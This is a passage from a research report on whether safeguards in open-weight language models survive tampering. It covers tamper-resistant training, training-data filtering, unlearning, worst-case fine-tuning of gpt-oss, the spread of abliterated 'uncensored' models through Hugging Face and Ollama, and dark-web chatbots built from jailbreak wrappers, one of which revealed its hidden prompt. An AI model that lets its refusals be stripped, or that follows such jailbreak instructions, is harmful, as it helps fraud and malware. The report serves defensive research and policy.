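where T measures how badly the safeguard does after an attack, E averages over the simulated attacks, R measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and a and b set how much each counts. The choice of T caused trouble. When the researchers simply rewarded large errors by the attacker, the model learned to produce enormous errors during the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, which pushed the attacked model towards guessing throughout.

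The finished models were tested with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The questions on hazardous subjects have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Hazardous questions, no defence | Hazardous questions, TAR after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
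| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR was a large improvement, since models with older defences recovered to above 60% on biosecurity after the same attacks. But it lowered scores on everything else by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing hazardous knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

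Two other teams later found that TAR held up poorly against retraining and damaged the model's fluency, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers then break the best defences within several hundred training steps.

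This is partly because developers can only train a model against attacks they have thought of. TAR was weaker against some forms of retraining that its training had not included. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found the same problem in models trained to withstand abliteration. The models still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, but ordinary retraining had removed the refusals from all of them by the first check, after eight steps.

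### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reasoned that a model can't reveal what it never learned. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their software first compared every document with a list of technical terms. Most documents passed, and those with two or more matches went to a small language model, which checked whether the text was really about a dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text.

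The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier defences. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid another defence, called circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

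The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding data to train on. They used an existing, fairly harmless research dataset from a project that had cost more than $200,000. Assembling a dataset of truly dangerous methods would take rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of a barrier this need for expertise is. It is at least a better barrier than refusal, since a person with the expertise to build such a dataset has less need of the model's help.

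A more awkward weakness of filtering is that models can still use information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is weaker now that AI agents search the web and read the results themselves. A model that knows little about a field might search it badly, as human novices do compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

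The researchers also mixed false information about biological threats into the training text, expecting this to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned to recognise the vocabulary from the fake documents.

All this evidence comes from small models that the team never trained to hold a conversation, tested mostly with multiple-choice questions on a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from innocent text. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, a larger model, which suggests that success depends on how the filtering is done. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell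 what went wrong.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking or persuasion

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small and recognisable share of documents. One example is how a particular mutation affects a particular virus. Researchers discover such effects in the laboratory, relatively few papers describe them, and a model that has never seen those papers can't easily deduce the effects from the rest of the internet. A developer can remove the papers from the training data and still have a model that can explain basic biology, such as photosynthesis.

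Hacking is different because defenders and attackers learn much the same things. A programmer fixing a flaw has to understand how someone would exploit it, and that information also appears in security courses, software updates and ordinary discussions of bugs. Removing all of it would make the model a worse coding assistant, and coding help is one of the main reasons people want the model. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which nobody yet knows how well filtering works.

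Persuasion requires little factual knowledge, and a model learns it from advertising, speeches, novels and letters of apology. A fake bank email may differ from a real one only in that its claims are false. So even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model could still write a friendly, urgent message asking someone to confirm a payment.

The willingness to help with harm also seems too general to filter out. Two teams that removed toxic or harmful text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards. They suggested that a model needs to have seen some harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is true of tendencies such as rudeness or compliance but not of precise scientific knowledge, which fits the results so far.

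If they are right, the most promising defence addresses the danger that worries Amodei most but does little to prevent fraud, propaganda and much of hacking.

### Removing a skill afterwards

Developers would much rather finish a model, test it, and remove any dangerous abilities they find, because retraining from scratch is expensive and a mistake in the filter may not show until the end. Removing abilities after training is called unlearning. Tse and colleagues warn that these methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge rather than delete it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods.

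In November 2026 Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, published a broad test of methods for removing a chosen ability from a model. The removal had to last even if an attacker retrained or abliterated the model, and it had to leave related skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with up to eight billion weights. No method met all three requirements: removing the ability, keeping it removed and preserving related skills.

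Sometimes a different kind of question could still draw out the knowledge, so even perfectly consistent refusal is poor evidence that a model has forgotten something. Two models refused all 159 questions like "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then gave each model a few candidate cities and asked, yes or no, whether each one was the capital. When the right answer was among the candidates, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for an unaltered model. An attacker would have gained nothing here, because the weaker model that supplied the candidates was right about as often by itself.

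Attempts to remove a model's ability in Perl showed how closely its skills are entangled. In one run that edited the whole network, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell slowly, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, leaving little chance to stop at the right moment. In a set of five such runs, three damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. When the researchers added Bash to the material they were trying to preserve, all five new runs still damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. Edits confined to one layer of the network spared the neighbouring languages, but those models regained at least half of their lost Perl ability from eight training examples.

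If a developer can't remove a model's knowledge of Perl without damaging its knowledge of Bash, separating attack from defence in computer security looks very hard. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody has shown that networks store dangerous skills the way they store programming languages, and larger models may organise their knowledge differently. Proud and Fram plan to try confining knowledge of a dangerous subject to a separate part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release.

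They also found that saving a model can undo some of the removal. Developers often publish a model's numbers with fewer decimal places than they used in training, and this rounding can erase small edits. In some early runs, the removal looked 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved copy than during training. A developer who tests only the training version could release a model that retains more information than the tests showed.

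Proud and Fram think open-weight models have not yet reached the level at which this kind of removal becomes critical, which leaves time to improve it. Their view is hard to reconcile with Brockman's warning about hacking, although Proud and Fram are mainly concerned with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

A developer can also assume that someone will strip the safeguards, and test how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, which are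 security puzzles with a hidden answer.

The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High", a threshold for dangerous ability in its safety rules. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but didn't advance the frontier by much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI says that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining.

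This is a more realistic test than measuring how often the released version refuses. OpenAI used its own training tools and expertise, which few criminals could match in 2025. METR (2025), an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether the weights should be released. OpenAI ran the experiments, chose the threshold and decided whether to release the weights.

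The result also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers can retrain the same weights with better methods, data and tools as they appear. The test also didn't measure whether safeguards can last. It justified the release on the grounds that the model was too weak to be very dangerous without them, and a developer can't make that argument once its model is strong enough to be very dangerous.

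*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats retraining of this kind as necessary for judging the worst case. Few developers seem to do it. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### What would show that safeguards can last

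Proud and Fram write the goal down as two conditions. In simplified form, for a protected model θ:

- loss of useful abilities in θ ≤ ε
- max over attacks a and question formats f of score(a(θ), f) ≤ τ

Here ε is the most damage the developer will accept, τ is the highest score on the dangerous task that still counts as safe, and the attacks include everything an attacker could do within a given budget. The maximum over attacks matters because an attacker needs only one that works, but Tamirisa and colleagues reported averages over theirs.

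With enough retraining on enough data, anyone can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues accept, so a useful result has to show how much time and money that takes. The number of training steps is a poor measure, because 10,000 of them take less than a day. It would be much more useful to show that restoring a dangerous ability costs roughly as much as getting it some other way, such as by hiring an expert or training an unprotected model.

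In a strong test of a biology safeguard, a developer would filter the training data of a model close to the frontier and give the weights to an independent team that includes biologists. The team would have several months, a budget in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, web search, and freedom to combine any attacks. If novices using the team's altered model then planned laboratory work no better than novices with a search engine, while ordinary biologists still found the released version useful, that would be strong evidence that the safeguard works. Nobody has reported anything like it. For hacking, the team would have to find the model bad at breaking into systems but still good at repairing them, and no defence tested so far has come close to that. Either result would protect people only until someone released an equally capable model without the safeguard.

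## How uncensored models spread, and what takedowns achieve

Developers can't yet build lasting safeguards into a downloadable model, so the next point of control is the websites that distribute altered copies. Most users get an uncensored model ready-made from a site such as Hugging Face or Ollama, and the company that runs the site can delete it. How much deletion achieves depends on how many other copies exist, who makes them, and how quickly somebody would replace the deleted ones.

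### From maker to application

10a Labs traced this supply from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidate pages, which GPT-5 then sorted. A typical uncensored model passes through three pairs of hands:

1. A maker removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result. 10a Labs counted 3,471 of these originals from at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom published only one.
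2. A repackager compresses the original, usually by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on an ordinary computer, and uploads the smaller version to a new page. 10a Labs counted 8,164 repackaged copies, or 2.4 for each original.
3. A programmer builds an application around one of the copies, like the 1,643 that 10a Labs found on GitHub.

Only 24% of the makers also repackage models. Repackagers take whatever makers have posted publicly, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. The busiest repackaging account produced 36% of all the copies. It takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far, and has automated much of the work. Together with two other accounts, it produced 52% of the copies. One of those two says it belongs to the same team as the busiest account, so the three accounts may be only two operations.

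The number of copies per original varied widely around the average of 2.4. Other people repackaged one maker's 192 originals about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine copies each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two.

Programmers can build harmful tools with uncensored models without altering the models further. 10a Labs describes a developer who published two hacking tools that run on the same uncensored model. The malicious part of such tools is the instructions and software connections that the developer adds. Another 110 applications mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can talk to an uncensored model through a bot without installing anything.

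10a Labs' figure of 25% for explicitly malicious applications depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, whereas 10a Labs' category also includes hacking, fraud and malicious software. The two teams searched differently and at different times, and 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

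### After the automated tool

Until late 2025, makers needed some technical skill to abliterate or retrain a model. Weidmann's tool Heretic reduced abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's original models.

Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the 22 months before Heretic. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users were also less likely to stop after one model (about 49% did, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used retraining methods).

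Heretic explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, but the rest still came to roughly 155 a month, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. Makers also had more models to choose from. Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, were the basis of 1% of new uncensored pages in early 2024 and of 43% to 55% from spring 2025 onwards.

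Growth in applications accelerated in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, which lets people download and run a model with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is available in Ollama's library. Programmers seem to care more about convenience than about how many models exist. However, this inference rests largely on timing, and rising interest in AI applications of every kind in 2025 could also explain the growth.

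All of 10a Labs' counts come from a single pass by one AI classifier. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers counted pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and the same model can appear on many pages. They covered only public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, which leaves out private files, self-hosted models, and Chinese sites such as ModelScope and Gitee.

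### Tracing models through their relatives

A keyword search can miss an uncensored model if its maker doesn't advertise it as one. Testing every model is impractical because Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take more than 13 years. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* instead used family links, which show which models were built from which. A model made by training an uncensored model further on harmful examples is probably uncensored too, whatever its page says.

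They collected 17,104 models, most of them by searching for words such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 sets of training data. They then drew a network in which each point is a model or dataset and each line shows that one came from another through training, merging, compression or copying. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, and trained a neural network to label the rest. For each point v, the network combines information from its neighbours u:

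h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is a list of numbers that summarises the description of neighbour u, W is a transformation that the network learns, and α(v,u) is the weight given to u when classifying v. The network then turns h′(v) into a probability that v is uncensored. On models with known labels, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching.

The method identified 11,598 uncensored models. About three-quarters of them were compressed versions of other models, so here too copies greatly outnumbered originals.

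To check the result, the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models that the method had identified. They concluded that all 84 were uncensored, although on average the models still refused almost a third of the prompts. The researchers drew only 48 of the models at random, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, and then added the models those 48 were derived from. Even a fully random sample of 84 with no misidentified models would be compatible with an error rate of about 3.5%, or some 400 of the 11,598.

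### What downloads can and cannot show

The models averaged 15,461 downloads, and 25 had more than a million. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. This means that the French company Mistral released it after pretraining, without moderation, so it had no safeguards to remove. It fits the study's definition, which covers any model without proper filtering or ethical safeguards, but developers commonly use base models as the starting point for ordinary products.

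This affects the download totals because three of the ten most downloaded models came from Mistral and four from EleutherAI, the research group that worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Those seven models account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the roughly 179 million that the study's average implies. By contrast, 92% of the models had 10,000 downloads or fewer. Base models can be misused, and the sellers of one dark-web chatbot said it ran on an EleutherAI model. But the download figures don't show that 179 million people tried to get an AI system without its safeguards, or even that there were 179 million attempts to get one.

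Download counts don't show how many people use a model or what they use it for. A company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, while one person can download it once and offer it to thousands of customers. A novelist's download also counts the same as a fraudster's, so evidence of harm has to come from cases where someone knows how the model was used. Downloads are better evidence of which models people find convenient, and a fall in downloads after a takedown could show whether the takedown reduced demand or moved it elsewhere.

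### What hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the site's policy. These bans depend on a model's purpose and don't mention removing refusals. A developer may therefore stay within the rules when describing a model as "unrestricted", but would break them by offering the same weights for hacking.

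Hugging Face can remove content, suspend an account or take the milder step of "unranking" a page, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It may also act against material that fits none of its listed categories. One clause requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, which ConductAtlas lists as a duty of Australian users.

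However, Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints. Anyone can report a model from its page, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred users and authors to settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". The researchers who traced the 11,598 models found that 16.5% carried a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which they took as a sign of moderation, but people still downloaded the labelled models.

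In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same maker still offered another GLM-5.3 model that didn't refuse requests, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other makers' models also remained, including one whose creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

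If the company had simply been enforcing its ban on models designed for attack, it should have removed several more. Perhaps nobody reported the others. Either way, uploaders can learn little from the decision except to choose less provocative names.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the site will continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder" and says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but he doesn't mention uncensored models. Nvidia could pay for much more moderation than Hugging Face can, but it also profits when people buy chips to run models themselves.

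Ollama's rules are less detailed, which matters because many applications rely on it. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires lawful use and forbids users to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". Ollama can suspend accounts, but the terms include a removal procedure only for copyright and trademark complaints. The terms have no specific rule about models that don't refuse requests.

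People use GitHub to share the tools and applications, but most of the models are shared elsewhere. GitHub's rule on AI bans projects that promote or support using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. Moderators look at the whole project, including its marketing and the sites it links to. A general tool for removing refusals seems to fall outside this rule unless its developers promote it for one of those purposes. GitHub's separate rules against phishing and other abuse may still apply to some hacking tools.

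ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, is relevant here mainly because it hosts uncensored models that also appear on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 1,670 uncensored models on ModelScope and 2,473 on OpenCSG, another Chinese site. Across five such sites, it found 3,826 models, or 33% of the total, that had come from Hugging Face. The researchers told all the sites what they had found. OpenCSG and WiseModel, which hosted one of the models, promised improvements, but the study records no such promise from ModelScope.

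### Licences as a control

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in a model's licence. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that ten leading developers all published lists of permitted and prohibited uses but revealed little about how they put these into practice. As of October 2025, Google's terms for its Gemma models extended the restrictions to modified versions. Meta gives an email address for reporting people who break the rules for Llama.

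These terms are hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home under a false name. Businesses that operate openly are easier to find, but they break licences too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 98 uncensored models behind 52 commercial or free web applications. The licences of 25 of those models prohibited commercial use, and 25 of the applications were violating those licences.

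A licence could still help a developer get copies removed. Hugging Face and Ollama both have a procedure for copyright complaints, so a developer might argue that a modified copy infringes its rights because the maker broke the licence. This depends on whether copyright covers model weights, which is legally unsettled, and on whether the developer wants to pursue its own users. If the licence allows any use and any modification, the developer has no grounds for a complaint.

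### Whether takedowns fail

10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because copies survive on other accounts and sites. Somebody can copy the model again from a single surviving page. In a hypothetical case where a site finds nine out of ten pages that carry banned models and misses the rest at random, a model on four pages has a 34% chance of surviving on at least one, and a model on ten pages has a 65% chance.

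The site could improve takedowns by following the links between pages and removing an original's known copies along with it. Repackagers often name the model they started from, which is the information the network method relies on. Uploaders would probably respond by hiding where their models came from, but that would also make the models harder for users to find and trust.

A company that removes a model from its own site cannot remove it from other companies' sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, banned models that recreated real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Image models may attract a more determined community than language models do, but language model files are just as easy to move.

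A hosting site can disable malicious models, but copies may remain on other sites. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face and found five with malicious files. Two of them, advertised as uncensored models, contained a program that would let an attacker control the user's computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled all five within two days of the findings, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama.

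Cornelißen identified the copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Sites could share fingerprints and block exact copies automatically. But compressing a model again changes its fingerprint, so this would work poorly against people who repackage models. Finding a hidden program is also easier than deciding whether a model refuses too little, especially when the site has no rule against such models.

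The strongest reason to think takedowns could work is that so few accounts do the repackaging. If Hugging Face removed the three largest accounts, about 4,200 copies would disappear, but almost 4,000 copies and all the originals would remain. Because 10a Labs counted pages, its figures don't show how many models would lose their last compressed version. One of the three accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which appear among the uncensored copies, so Hugging Face would do better to remove individual pages than to ban that account.

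The large repackaging accounts would also be fairly easy to replace. Compressing a model is routine, and Hugging Face offers a standalone service that does it. These accounts dominate because they are fast and take requests, and others could copy their methods. A takedown would have a lasting effect only if the site kept looking for new accounts that took their place.

The second-largest repackaging account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner left. Researchers could test the effect of the disappearance by looking for the 936 models on other pages and checking whether downloads of those versions rose. That would be better evidence of what takedowns achieve than the number of copies or the concentration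 of accounts.

Takedowns could still make uncensored models less convenient. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. 10a Labs found that applications multiplied as installation became easier, which supports his view. Removing uncensored models from Ollama's library might discourage more casual users than removing a larger number of obscure pages from Hugging Face.

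A takedown's effect on everyone else depends on how hard the model is to remake. As long as the official version and a tool like Heretic are available, a person can replace a small uncensored model in as little as a few minutes, according to NPR. Models with three to eight billion weights account for 41% of the pages 10a Labs found, so takedowns would probably achieve little against much of the current supply. Altering the largest models takes expensive hardware, and fewer people can store and share the results. Removing those models quickly might delay their spread for longer, but Hugging Face's October takedown didn't test this because another GLM-5.3 model without refusals was still on the site.

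## What dark-web chatbots really are

Criminals who don't want to find and run a model themselves can rent a chatbot. Sellers have offered such chatbots on hacking forums since 2023, often claiming to have built a new model for crime, though some buyers never received a chatbot. When researchers have managed to examine these products, they have usually found an ordinary model, closed or open, with instructions to ignore its rules.

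### WormGPT and the first wave

WormGPT, the product that made this trade famous, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. Its seller claimed to have trained it on malware and phishing templates, according to the news site CyberScoop, and said it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from EleutherAI. The developer shut it down within months. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the developer blamed bad publicity.

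The best evidence on this first wave comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University study whose title is short for "malicious LLM applications". The researchers examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 25 listings for 14 services, from 11 sellers. The earliest dated from April 2023, and most appeared that July and August.

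The researchers then tried to buy the services and obtained nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for BLACKHATGPT and the two most famous products, WormGPT and FraudGPT, but never received access, although all three websites promised to email it automatically. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. Other buyers complained on forums that WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD were scams.

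Lin and colleagues also found that two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They call this revenue "staggering", but it came from only 84 payments. Some of these may have arrived after the product closed, which Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) dates to August. The payments show that people wanted such a chatbot, but not whether they used it.

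The researchers read source code and watched network traffic to find out which models the services ran on. Three services hid their model, so the team trained a classifier to recognise the output of six likely candidates. It was about 87% accurate, and its results matched other evidence, such as a model name in one product's traffic. Of the seven services whose model the researchers identified, six ran on OpenAI's models and one on an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were only jailbreak prompts, sold for a few forum tokens.

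Lin and colleagues call OpenAI's older Davinci models "uncensored" because they would answer almost anything. The term can mislead, since these were closed models that ran on OpenAI's computers. Only one of the nine products, FreedomGPT, appears to have used an altered open-weight model.

### How well the first products worked

Lin and colleagues tested the nine products with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, making each request three times. Malicious code counted as a success if it compiled and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, didn't flag it. Phishing emails had to be readable and get past a spam filter. Scam websites had to work in a browser and pass VirusTotal.

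| Product | What it ran on | Price | Code that passed | Emails that passed | Scam sites that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (inferred) | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | Jailbreak prompts | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
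| FreedomGPT | Uncensored Llama 2 (inferred) | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | Jailbreak prompts | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did no better at anything than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The underlying model was a poor guide too. Three products that apparently ran on GPT-3.5 had success rates for code of 5%, 19% and 67%, probably because some sellers' jailbreaks worked better than others.

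A pass didn't prove that the output could hurt anyone. Two security professionals checked 30 pieces of code and 30 websites that had passed, and judged four of the pieces of code and three of the websites harmless. New code can also get past antivirus programs simply because nobody has seen it before. The sellers' advertisements supplied only five requests for emails and five for websites, so EscapeGPT's perfect score for scam sites is based on about 15 answers.

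In a harder test, the researchers asked the products for programs to exploit two publicly known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Many of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. On a training platform that is vulnerable by design, 7 of 39 programs succeeded, so the products could produce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a real target.

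The chatbots' phishing wasn't especially convincing either. In a survey of 83 American adults, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, which people presumably wrote. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were also suspicious of genuine emails, mistaking nearly four in ten for phishing, and they didn't see the senders' addresses. Most of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, a tactic people have learned to distrust.

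All these results come from 2023 models. A seller who puts a current model behind the same kind of website can offer much better code if the jailbreak works.

Paid products may have been the smaller part of the problem even then. Lin and colleagues found that Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people publish chatbots built on existing models, hosted another 198 chatbots that would write malicious material. All but two of the 198 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. People had used those on FlowGPT an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site. The researchers reported their findings to both sites in autumn 2023, but 70% of the malicious chatbots on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available the following March.

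### A name that anyone can use

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. Rapid7 says the modern versions share no code with the original. The security company Cato Networks tested two later versions. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that one, from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other, from February 2025, ran on Grok. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Cato's researchers described the Grok version as a wrapper, which is software that passes a customer's requests to another company's model and adds hidden instructions, in this case to get round Grok's safeguards.

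Lifetime access to WormGPT 4, another successor whose underlying model is unknown, starts at $220. Unit 42 got it to write a working program for encrypting a victim's files, a tool for stealing data and a ransom note, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*. KawaiiGPT, a free rival, did less well but still wrote convincing phishing messages. These results are better than those from the 2023 products. Unit 42 also concluded that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs", but its tests show only what the products can write, and the hundreds of subscribers on Telegram may include many curious people and some other researchers.

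Other names have come back too. The DarkGPT that Lin and colleagues tested stopped working in January 2024. According to Red Sky Alliance, in the first half of 2026 the security company Trellix found a DarkGPT in Russian-language Telegram channels that offered three free questions and then charged. Trellix couldn't tell whether the chatbot used its own modified model or someone else's service. Rapid7 regards most "GPT" brands as disposable labels that help sellers avoid takedowns or start again after a product fails.

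### Behind the newer products

Most information about the later products comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. These companies are more reliable about what a product runs on, which they can sometimes check, than about how many criminals use it.

| Product | Model behind it | Basis for saying so | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | Google's Gemini | Google confirmed the misuse | $300 a month |
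| Kriminal | Mainly Grok | Code on its own website | $12.99 to $99 a month |
| Unnamed leaked service | Mistral | Its leaked source code | $60 to $700 for products of this type |
| DIG AI | An OpenAI model | The operator's claim | No account needed |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | A low-confidence judgement by researchers | $22 to $75 a month |

Xanthorox has been tested the most thoroughly. Its developer, who began advertising it in October 2024, claims that it runs custom-built models on private servers and does not depend on any outside AI company. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, written for the security company Trend Micro, easily got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. These consisted largely of a jailbreak, which a truly uncensored model would not need, and a flirtatious female personality. The chatbot also identified its underlying model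 as Gemini Pro. This would be weak evidence by itself, since a model can be wrong about what it is, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox was using Google's models against the company's rules.

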